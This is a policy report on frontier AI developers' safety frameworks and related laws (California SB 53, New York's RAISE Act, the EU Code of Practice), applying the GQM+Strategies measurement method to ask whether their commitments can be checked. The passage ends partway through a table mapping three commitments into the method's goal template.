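# Tracing frontier AI developers' safety commitments to measurable indicators with GQM+Strategies

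## What have frontier AI developers promised, and how are the promises meant to be checked?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a growing number of them have published safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do about them. A company's commitments are the statements in its framework that outsiders can hold it to. Outsiders can check commitments about paperwork far more easily than commitments about preventing mass death. GQM+Strategies, a method software engineers devised for tying an organisation's goals to measurements, can be used to locate where checking becomes difficult. Nobody appears to have published a full application of it to safety frameworks.

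In these frameworks, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might have experts write questions about laboratory work and score the model's answers, or might test how far novices get on a task with the model's help. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the framework requires a stated response. The response usually consists of safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a limit on who may use the model. Developers also promise to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, because someone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

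An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for governments by an international group of researchers, gives an example: if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it will introduce stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Such commitments appeal to companies because they don't have to pay for a safeguard until a test shows that they need it, but this also makes the commitments depend heavily on the test.

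### Twelve frameworks in a little over two years

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the voluntary commitments published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a framework and to state the thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's press release, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

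Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The newest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, lists twelve signatories that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also counted at least twelve, more than double the number at the start of that year. Six signatories had published nothing when METR compiled its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The number of published frameworks may well be higher by now, given the laws described below.

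The December comparison sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks under nine headings. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the document. Nine describe capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt deployment, and eight say when they would halt development. Only seven commit to what METR calls capability elicitation, which means testing that brings out a model's full abilities. This gap matters because a test that fails to bring out an ability will not trigger the response that depends on it.

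These counts are only a rough guide, because METR records whether a promise is present, not how strong it is. METR also helped to invent the kind of policy it is describing. The policies keep changing, too. The index of METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest numbered 3.4, but the December comparison quotes version 2.2, which predates a February 2026 rewrite.

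### What the law now requires

Before 2026, an American company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond embarrassment. California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law, and the attorney general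 can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

That last provision is unusual because California lets the company decide what the thresholds say and then enforces whatever the company wrote. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify* on the grounds that developers hold much of the relevant expertise and that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to fix good rules in advance. They argue that the state should let companies design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes much the same case for starting with transparency, though the think tank is usually wary of regulation. The drawback is that companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague, since they can be fined for breaking them.

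New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's text closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The differences are small, but some affect how compliance can be checked. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new state office can write further rules. Illinois has enacted a third law on the same template. From 1 January 2028, it will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according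 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes practices that providers can rely on to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to enforce them, which includes [demanding access to models and ordering recalls], began a year later.

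*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists those powers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

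The Code is stricter about thresholds than the American statutes. Signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, the tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so a company could presumably comply with a threshold that cannot be tested. California may yet tighten its rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations, released in November 2026, that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced their own bill, but neither the recommendations nor the bill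 is law.

### Three kinds of commitment

METR's nine headings group promises by subject, but the form of a promise matters more for checking it. A company can promise to take an action, to reach a result, or to respond to a trigger.

Publishing a report is the plainest case of a promise to do something, and a company keeps that promise even if the report is poor. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anyone can check online whether it did, although companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Outsiders cannot see whether a company ran the tests it promised to run halfway through training, but an auditor with access to the company's records could answer that with a yes or a no.

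Some promises to reach a result give no figure for it. In the framework METR quotes, OpenAI promised to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a model with capabilities it classes as High. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy aimed to bring risk down to "acceptable levels". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives figures for the harm (one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage) but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

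Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much either. If the chance of one is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the figure is about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore hardly distinguishes a risk from one ten times smaller, and anyone judging the promise has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, the use of inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards, against models released up to July 2025. This measures one step on the way to harm, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify what rate would be low enough.

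To check an if-then commitment, an outsider has to establish both that the condition was met and that the promised response followed. The response is often easy enough to see, but the condition is harder to establish. The wording of four companies' thresholds for weapons assistance, again as METR quoted them in December 2025, shows this difficulty.

| Developer and threshold | Whom the model helps | How much help counts |
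|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
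| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled actor with a known threat, or a PhD-level expert with a novel one | "Meaningful uplift" |

The four descriptions concern the same worry, but they differ in the person they imagine and in the baseline, where they give one, so a model might cross one company's threshold but not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) argues that because thresholds are often incomparable or impossible to audit, a company can justify a given speed of deployment while claiming to meet commitments much like its competitors'. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while the science of assessing these risks is young. That is a fair point, and xAI and Magic, which rely heavily on benchmark scores, have to defend their choice of benchmark instead. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*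 (2026) lists the occasional lack of quantitative thresholds among the reasons the frameworks have "weak teeth".

A company's report that a model has crossed no threshold is also hard to interpret, because either the model lacks the ability or the tests missed it. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests before deployment could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. This was prudent, but no test had shown that the models could give such help. The developers looked at inconclusive results and decided to act as though the models could.

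Someone has to make this kind of decision whenever a company applies a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic's evidence on biological risk included trials with novices, a test of whether the model could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen, and the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Such tests produce numbers, such as a percentage of correct answers or a difference between two groups, but the threshold is worded as "significantly help". Nobody can tell from a score of 60% or 80% whether the help is significant until someone has stated, preferably before running the test, which question the score will be used to answer and what value would count as a yes.

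## How does GQM+Strategies get from a goal to a number, and how well has it been tested?

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model for dangerous abilities. *Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2010) reports that companies trying to measure their software projects often collected too much data, or the wrong data, and analysed too little of it. Developers and managers lost faith in the numbers, and the measurement programme often collapsed.

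Goal Question Metric (GQM) is a method for avoiding this. Its users state a goal, turn it into questions, and derive measurements from those questions, so they know what each number is for. *Technology package for the goal question metric paradigm* (Differding) gives the underlying principle that all data collection should rest on a written rationale. The method comes from the group that developed flight software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. *Utilizing GQM+Strategies for Business Value Analysis* (Mandić, Basili and colleagues, 2010) traces its foundations to the Software Engineering Laboratory at the start of the 1980s. Researchers devised GQM for their own studies, and software companies soon adopted it.

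### Goal, question, metric

A GQM user begins with a measurement goal. *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) divides this goal into five parts: what someone will measure (object), why (purpose), in which respect (focus), from whose viewpoint, and in what context. For example, a company might study its system testing (object) to evaluate it (purpose), looking at the faults that testers miss and that reach customers (focus), from the corporation's viewpoint, within one named organisation (context).

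Each part of the goal narrows down which data to collect. If the purpose is only to describe the testing, a count of missed faults is enough, but evaluating the testing also requires a standard to compare the count with. The viewpoint matters because a customer and a project manager may disagree about which faults are worth counting.

*GQM+Strategies in a Nutshell* (Basili, 2014) gives the example of a company that wants its programmers to be 10% more productive. The company can't tell whether it has succeeded unless it knows how productive its programmers are now. It therefore needs one measurement goal to establish a baseline from past projects and another to evaluate the change after it acts. The baseline goal leads to questions about how large the finished products were, how much effort the team spent on them, how many people were on the team and how well they knew the field. These questions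 lead to metrics such as the product's functional size, person-days of effort and years of experience.

The remaining component is the interpretation model, the rule for judging from the measured values whether the company met its goal. Suppose the team used to deliver 0.50 units of functionality per person-day. The target is then 0.55, and a later value of 0.57 supports the claim that the company reached it. A metric with a stated rule for interpreting it is called an indicator. The questions about experience matter here because, if the company had staffed its later projects with veterans, their experience might explain the whole rise to 0.57, without any effect from the new way of working.

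### The missing link to the business

GQM's own developers acknowledge that it is hard to link measurement goals for software to the organisation's higher goals. Basili, Heidrich and colleagues call this a "recognized weakness" in a shorter paper also titled *GQM+Strategies*. In their example, management decides that a product must reach the market in half the planned time, so somebody halves the software schedule, rarely with any discussion of trade-offs. Meanwhile, the software department spends money on improvements that never affect the company's results. According to *Determining the Impact of Business Strategies Using Principles from Goal-Oriented Measurement*, managers often rely on gut feeling to judge whether a business strategy has worked, and when they do have data, they may not know which higher goal it relates to.

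In 2007 they proposed an extension, GQM+Strategies, which links goals at different levels of an organisation through the strategies chosen to reach them. Their short paper gives the example of a company that wants more satisfied customers and whose strategy is to make its product more reliable. The software department can contribute most by letting fewer faults through to customers, so it sets that as its own goal and decides to improve its system testing. It then uses ordinary GQM to work out which fault data to collect. The test manager who counts faults and a director can both trace the connection between the fault count and customer satisfaction, starting from either end.

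A chain from a top goal through strategies and lower-level goals to measurements is called a cascade. The finished model, with all its goals, strategies, assumptions, measurements and links, is called the grid. Other methods do part of what GQM+Strategies does. The popular Balanced Scorecard, for instance, helps managers set business goals from four perspectives but gives them little help in linking those goals to individual projects.

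Strategies link the goals at one level to those at the next. Different people measure profit and new software features, and a goal about features belongs beneath a goal about profit only because somebody has decided to pursue profit by adding features. That decision might be a mistake.

### Six tasks and eight fields

The longer 2007 paper divides the work into six tasks. First, an organisation defines a business goal and writes it out in a template. Second, it lists strategies that might achieve the goal and picks the most promising one, considering feasibility, cost and benefit. Third, it plans how to measure both the goal and the strategy, with measurement goals, questions, metrics and an interpretation model. The other three tasks repeat this work one level down. The organisation works out what its strategy requires of the people below and states this as a lower-level goal, chooses a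 strategy for that goal, and plans how to measure both. It can repeat tasks three to six many times, and it usually stops when it reaches steps that someone can easily carry out.

The goal template has eight fields. The table shows how Basili and colleagues filled them in for two goals of ABC, their example company, which sells information services over the web.

| Field | What it records | ABC's business goal | ABC's software goal |
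|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | What the organisation will do | Increase | Deliver |
| Focus | The quality it wants to affect | Net income | More usable functionality, taken from customers' requests |
| Object | The thing that has this quality | ABC's web services | Each release of the software |
| Magnitude | How much | 10% a year | 5% more than the previous release |
| Timeframe | By when | Annually, beginning in two years | Every six months, beginning in two years |
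| Scope | Who is responsible | Development groups at CMMI level 2 or higher | Web service projects at CMMI level 2 or higher |
| Constraints | What may get in the way | Resources; keeping up CMMI levels | The same, plus the ability to estimate cost and schedule |
| Relations | Other goals it helps or hinders | Goals about CMMI | Accurate estimates; higher CMMI levels |

CMMI is a model for rating how mature an organisation's development processes are. The 2014 version of the template drops the activity field and keeps the other seven.

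This template is easy to confuse with GQM's five-part one. Its eight fields describe a state the organisation wants to bring about, while GQM's five parts describe what someone needs to find out. For example, ABC's management wants 10% more profit, and the matching measurement goal is to analyse the trend in profit. ABC could meet that measurement goal even if profits fell.

The magnitude field does the most to make a goal measurable, but it can also introduce mistakes. Mandić and colleagues fill in the template for a goal of increasing customer satisfaction with a product, and enter the magnitude as a 15% reduction in complaints within 12 weeks of release. Complaints are much easier to count than satisfaction, but a dissatisfied customer may switch to a competitor without ever complaining. The measure therefore depends on the assumption that complaints track satisfaction closely enough,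 and the template's eight fields have no place to record that assumption.

### Context factors and assumptions

The people who build a grid record their reasons separately from the goals, strategies and links between them, as either context factors or assumptions. A context factor is a known fact about the organisation or its surroundings that shaped a choice. An assumption is something the builders presume but aren't sure of, and a link in the grid depends on it. At ABC, one context factor is that revenue depends on how often customers use the service, because they pay for access and get the software free. The assumptions are that added functions will please customers and that pleased customers will use the service more.

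Basili describes an assumption as a placeholder for something the organisation must evaluate through measurement. If a company has no record of its programmers' past productivity, for example, it can start from an expert's guess, label the guess as an assumption, and replace it once it has real figures. Münch, Fagerholm and colleagues (2013), in *Experiences and Insights from Applying GQM+Strategies in a Systems Product Development*, go further and write that assumptions "can be seen as hypotheses". This fits because an assumption about a link implies a prediction that data can contradict. If ABC adds functions for two years and customers use the service no more than before, the assumption was wrong, and so was the reason for putting the software goal under the profit goal.

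Writing assumptions down also shows what to reconsider when one turns out to be wrong. ABC's grid includes the assumption that only a few people will need training in new planning methods, so the cost will stay reasonable. If everyone needs the training, ABC can look up which goals and strategies depend on that assumption and reconsider only those.

### The ABC example from top to bottom

ABC considered three ways to raise its profit: adding functions to encourage use, charging more, and cutting development costs. It chose to add functions in regular, frequent releases. The profit goal covers only ABC's more mature development groups, so Basili and colleagues record the assumption that there are enough of these groups for a 15% improvement in them to produce 10% across the whole organisation. If the other groups' profits stayed flat, the mature groups would have to account for two thirds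 of total profit. ABC could check their share in its accounts before committing to the target.

At the second level, the software developers' goal is to release a new version every six months with at least 5% more functionality than the last, while keeping the cost within 10% of the estimate. To achieve this, they chose MoSCoW, a technique in which developers and customers sort requests into those the product must have, should have, could have and won't have this time. They also chose COCOMO, a model for estimating software costs. Two context factors are that ABC can call on an expert who recommends MoSCoW and that nobody at ABC has used it before.

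ABC makes three assumptions at this level. One is that it can estimate the percentage of functionality in a release using a proxy such as lines of code, function points (a standard count of what software does for its users) or the number of requests fulfilled. These proxies could produce quite different estimates, because a programmer can write many lines of code without adding anything a customer would notice. The other two assumptions are that someone weights the requests by difficulty and importance, and that customers keep making new requests.

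At the third level, the goal is for a single development group to apply the two techniques effectively. The group's strategy is to train people, buy tools and try the techniques on one project. The 2007 version of the example, which covers only MoSCoW, lists the questions for this trial: how closely the project followed the process, whether customers use the changed functions more often, how many new requests went into the release, what share of the "must have" requests the team cleared from the backlog, and how much the training cost.

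GQM+Strategies provides no way to calculate how much added functionality will produce a given profit. A company has to supply that figure from its own experience and record it as an assumption. In the invented ABC example, two releases a year with 5% more functionality each add up to about 10.25% more functionality per year, but this is unrelated to the 10% profit target. The 2007 version of the example had a 15% profit target, and ABC assumed from experience that the same 5% per release would be enough to reach it.

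### Reading the results back up

The interpretation model for the profit goal starts as a single comparison and becomes more detailed as the lower levels take shape. With the software goal included, it runs as follows for each year from the second onwards:

- If profit is at least 1.1 times the previous year's, ABC has met its profit goal.
- If profit is lower than that, look at the releases.
  - If they added as much functionality as planned, then either an assumption is wrong or ABC chose the wrong strategy for raising profit.
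  - If they added less than planned, then the software developers' strategy did not work, and the strategy for raising profit may still be the right one.

Suppose profit rises from $10 million to $10.6 million, short of the $11 million that ABC needed. If the year's releases each added 6% more functionality, ABC carried out its plan, but the plan didn't raise profit enough. If they added 2%, ABC never really carried out the plan, and abandoning it would be premature. Profit is the same in both cases, so ABC can tell them apart only by using the lower-level measurement of added functionality.

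The model also covers the case in which profit rises without the extra functionality. Combining the 2007 and 2010 papers gives four possible results.

| | Software goal met | Software goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit goal met | The results fit the strategy and its assumptions | An assumption is wrong; perhaps one popular feature produced the whole gain |
| Profit goal missed | An assumption is wrong, or adding functionality was the wrong strategy | The developers' strategy failed; adding functionality may still be the right way to raise profit |

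The upper left cell, where ABC meets both goals, counts as a success in the interpretation model and has no further branch. But profit might have risen for another reason, such as a competitor going out of business. To show that the added functions caused the gain, ABC would need a comparison that the model doesn't require, for example between customers who received the new release early and others who received it late.

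When profit falls short despite good releases, the model can show only that either the assumptions or the strategy is at fault. ABC expects better functionality to increase satisfaction, satisfaction to increase usage, and usage to increase profit, but the two upper levels of the grid measure only functionality and profit. If ABC also measured satisfaction and usage, it could see which step failed. The 2007 trial included a question about whether customers use the changed functions more often, which covers part of this gap, but the trial involved only one project.

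When a company meets its profit goal but misses its software goal, Basili and colleagues treat this as a reason to investigate. If ABC doesn't understand why it made its profit, it has no grounds for expecting to make it again next year, and it may be paying for releases that contribute nothing.

### Starting in the middle, and starting again

The ABC example runs from the top down, but the 2007 paper states that there is "no strict sequence" and that an organisation may work top-down, bottom-up, in parallel or from somewhere in the middle. One reason is that nobody can finish the interpretation model for a high-level goal before the lower-level goals exist, as the branches about functionality show. Another is that most organisations already measure something and can begin by asking which goal each existing measurement serves. Kowalczyk, Barthel and colleagues (2011), in *A Deployment Process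 for Strategic Measurement Systems*, include a step in which the organisation gathers its existing goals, strategies and measures and looks for gaps and conflicts among them.

Basili describes a repeating cycle of six phases for building and revising the grid, preceded by an initial phase to secure resources and plan the work. In the first two phases, the organisation describes its situation and builds the grid. In the third, it plans how to carry out the strategies and collect the data, and in the fourth it does so, making small corrections to the grid as it goes. In the fifth, it analyses which goals it reached and looks for the causes of success and failure. In the sixth, it records what it has learned and asks for changes. The cycle comes from the Quality Improvement Paradigm, an earlier method for software organisations from the same NASA group, and resembles the plan-do-check-act cycle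 used in manufacturing.

Revising goals is a normal part of this cycle. An organisation that discovers a false assumption or an overlooked fact about its surroundings may need to change its goals, its strategies, how it measures, or how it interprets the measurements. Kowalczyk and colleagues recommend matching the revisions to the organisation's planning calendar. If senior management reviews its goals every two years and the software department every year, their parts of the grid should be revised on those same schedules.

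### What the case studies tested

When Basili and colleagues introduced the method in 2007, they had applied it retrospectively to several projects but had not yet used it from start to finish. Later published cases mostly describe organisations building grids and contain much less about what happens when they use them.

The most detailed study is of Elektrobit, a Finnish company whose wireless division develops specialised handsets and other devices. A team from the University of Helsinki began work with the division in December 2011 and held five workshops with its staff between February and May 2012. The researchers redrew the grid between workshops, and the company's representatives corrected it at the next one. *The Effects of GQM+Strategies on Organizational Alignment* (Münch, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2013) reports 19 goals in the first version of the grid, then 12, 10, 17 and 18.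 The number rose in the fourth version because reconsidering the hardware and software platform shared by the company's products led the team to split five goals into twelve.

They also counted linked goals, those connected to at least one other goal in the grid. Two of the 12 goals were linked in the second version, 9 of 10 in the third, and all of them in the last two. The researchers had made six predictions about how the grid would develop, such as a falling share of new goals and a rising share of linked ones. They found support for five and could not assess the sixth, about split goals, because splitting happened only once. They concluded that the method had harmonised and aligned the company's goals.

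These counts can't support so strong a conclusion. Building a grid involves linking goals, so a finished grid will have linked goals whether or not the company works any differently. The researchers argue that their construct validity (the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure) should be high because they counted the basic units of the grid using clear definitions. Clear definitions make a count repeatable, but they don't show that a line on a diagram corresponds to two departments working toward the same goal. The researchers acknowledge that the company had not yet carried out the strategies, and that a full account of the benefits would require this. Elektrobit's metrics for the individual goals did not exist yet either, so the case never reached the step from a goal to a number.

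The companion paper on the same project, *Experiences and Insights*, offers more persuasive but less tidy evidence. Elektrobit's managers began with three goals: better predictability, more accurate schedules and greater transparency inside the organisation. In the second workshop, the group asked why accurate schedules mattered and answered that they let the company keep its promises to customers. Customer satisfaction, which had not been in the grid, became the top goal. Münch and colleagues also report problems. Many early goals were too abstract to measure. Participants found it hard to tell goals from strategies, and the researchers recommend leaving strategies until later. Recent changes in the company had left some staff roles unclear, and the group dropped some goals and strategies because they would soon be out of date.

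*Aligning Software-related Strategies in Multi-Organizational Settings* (Kowalczyk, Münch and colleagues, 2010) describes a grid built at the Japanese space agency, JAXA, with 23 goals, their strategies and 23 matching measurement models. The grid covered the agency's top level, its projects, its software improvement group and its outside suppliers. Building it took about 18 person-days from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE and 9 from JAXA, which is little effort for a model of that size. Many of JAXA's engineering measures fitted into the grid unchanged, but the top-level goals needed new ones.

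One of the new models measures how much a JAXA unit improves the technology that projects use. A technology's impact is the share of possible uses in which projects have adopted it, multiplied by its average effectiveness. If a new way of checking code could be used in 40 projects, 12 have adopted it, and it reduces faults by 20% on average, its impact is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The unit's score is the average impact of the technologies it has introduced, and it meets its goal if the score reaches a threshold. On paper, this is a complete path from a goal to a number, but the study covers only the modelling, and the published version leaves out the target values because they were confidential.

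The link between goal and measure is weaker for higher-level goals. One of JAXA's three top goals was to improve taxpayer satisfaction. The team linked this goal to mission efficiency, assuming that people who fund a mission don't want their money wasted. JAXA could then assess taxpayers' satisfaction from how efficiently it used its resources, without surveying taxpayers. Kowalczyk and colleagues note that comparing the money spent with the value taxpayers perceive would need representative data from taxpayers themselves. The assumption is reasonable up to a point, but an efficient mission won't satisfy a taxpayer who thinks space exploration is a waste of money.

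The 2011 paper on deployment summarises five industrial applications: at JAXA, a European telecommunications company, a European automotive supplier, an Asian insurer and a German research project with several industrial partners. The automotive supplier used its grid to show which goals would suffer if management cut a budget, and the insurer found gaps between its goals, its strategies and the data it collected. But Kowalczyk and colleagues add that most of the studies so far had only set up a grid and not reached the phase of using and maintaining it.

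Münch and colleagues report that *Early Empirical Assessment of the Practical Value of GQM+Strategies* (Mandić, Harjumaa and colleagues, 2010) used a revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks levels of learning, and concluded that the method was valuable in practice for the one company it examined. Such a scale presumably captures how well people understood the method and could use it, but it would not show whether the company did better than it would have without the method.

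These papers also share authors. Jürgen Münch, one of the method's originators, co-wrote both Elektrobit papers, the JAXA paper and the summary of the five applications. Developers of a method are often the first to test it, and these were frank about the limits of their work. But none of these cases compares an organisation that used GQM+Strategies with a similar one that did not, or follows a top-level goal long enough to see whether the measurements led to better decisions.

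Basili would probably reply that this is the wrong standard. In his 2014 chapter he argues that the grid is valuable even to an organisation that never collects any data, because everyone can see the plan and their own part in it. The Elektrobit workshops support this, because the managers learned something about their goals before they had measured anything. The interpretation model offers a different benefit, which is finding out from data whether a strategy worked. The case studies give hardly any evidence for that benefit, though they give decent evidence for the one Basili describes.

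### Objections to the method

GQM+Strategies answered the complaint that GQM left measurements cut off from the organisation's larger goals, but its users have since raised other complaints. After the JAXA project, Kowalczyk and colleagues wrote that a grid shows that one goal influences another, but not how strongly. This matters most when something changes; if JAXA lowered its target for one goal, the grid would show which other goals might suffer but not how badly. They also pointed out that nobody had a formal framework for evaluating the method, so they could report only that the customer was satisfied. They proposed modelling the dependencies and outside influences in more detail and developing a standard way to assess costs and benefits, but both were still plans in 2010.

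A grid can also be internally consistent and still lead an organisation to pursue something that isn't worth the money. Mandić and colleagues address this by adding value goals, which use the same eight fields but are about other goals. A value goal might be to evaluate what a planned product upgrade is worth over a given period at an acceptable level of risk. Every level of the organisation contributes estimates of cost and benefit, which are largely assumptions at first and are replaced with actual data as the work proceeds. This gives managers a structured way to judge whether a goal is worthwhile, although early judgements can be no more reliable than the assumptions behind them.

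Grids with many goals also quickly become hard to read, and several of the companies asked for software to draw and filter them. Münch and colleagues worked with spreadsheets and graphics programs, which were too cumbersome to use live during workshops.

GQM+Strategies users derive metrics from their own organisation's goals and circumstances. Münch and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and it usually is one for a company trying to run itself better. But it makes companies harder to compare, because two grids with the same top goal may have no metric in common. COBIT, a framework for managing corporate IT, makes comparison easier by using a fixed set of metrics.

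### GQM applied to an AI Act duty

GQM without the strategies has already been used in AI governance. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz used GQM to grade these summaries. They divided transparency into clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness into accessibility and comprehension. They then set a separate goal for assessing each of these six qualities in each of eight sections of the summary. That makes 48 combinations, although the paper reports 42 goals.

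From these goals they derived 242 metrics, most of them narrow. For example, one metric is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for the item's importance. Averaging these scores gives a percentage and a letter grade for transparency and for usefulness.

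In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They graded four summaries from other providers, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models got the highest grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for its Phi-4 model, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

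This goes further than the Elektrobit and JAXA studies because it used real data to reach a judgement. The difference between an A+ and an F is also large enough that small changes in the weights would hardly reverse it. Finer distinctions are less reliable because the researchers set the weights themselves, one of them scored each summary before another checked the scores, and they tested whether the grades were fair by comparing them with their own impressions. The evaluators also had access only to the published documents, not the training data. They could judge whether a provider had filled in the form clearly and fully, but a provider that left a dataset out of an otherwise careful summary might still have earned an A.

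## Can a published safety commitment be written as a measurable goal?

Blankvoort and colleagues could grade training-data summaries because an official form specified what each summary had to contain. No such form exists for safety commitments, but the eight-field goal template from GQM+Strategies can be used instead. An evaluator can move on to identifying questions and metrics for a commitment once it fills all eight fields. If any field is empty, someone has to fill it in before a test result can count for or against the commitment.

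The table in this section puts three commitments into the template. The mapping was made for this report. Neither the developers nor the European Commission wrote their texts in this form, and another reader might fill in some cells differently.

### Three commitments in eight fields

The first commitment concerns biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". This text dates from April 2025 and may soon change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes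 a rewrite in progress. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts biological tests by the framework's two levels, High and Critical.

The second comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches Cyber uplift level 1 if it helps enough with "high impact" cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google will release such a model outside the company only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement draws on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the developer has reduced the risk far enough.

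The third is the risk acceptance duty in the EU's Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code must set criteria for which risks it will accept and apply them with a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the model's risks meet those criteria.

In the table, "filled" means that the text specifies what belongs in the field, "open" means that the text leaves this for someone else to specify, and "undefined" means that the text uses a word nobody has defined.

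| Field | OpenAI: biological High threshold | Google: Cyber uplift level 1 | EU Code: risk acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Filled: minimise | Filled: reduce | Filled: limit |
| Focus | Filled: risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Undefined: harm at "severe" scale from "high impact" attacks | Filled: the systemic risks the company has identified |
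| Object | Filled, but only a test can identify it: any model that reaches High | Filled, but only a test can identify it: any model that reaches the level | Filled: each model the Code covers |
| Magnitude | Undefined: "sufficiently" | Undefined: an "acceptable level" | Open: the company sets its own criteria |
| Timeframe | Filled with an event: before deployment | Filled with an event: before external deployment | Filled with an event: before going ahead |
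| Scope | Filled: the chief executive or a delegate, advised by a safety group | Undefined: the "appropriate governance function" | Open: the company assigns responsibility |
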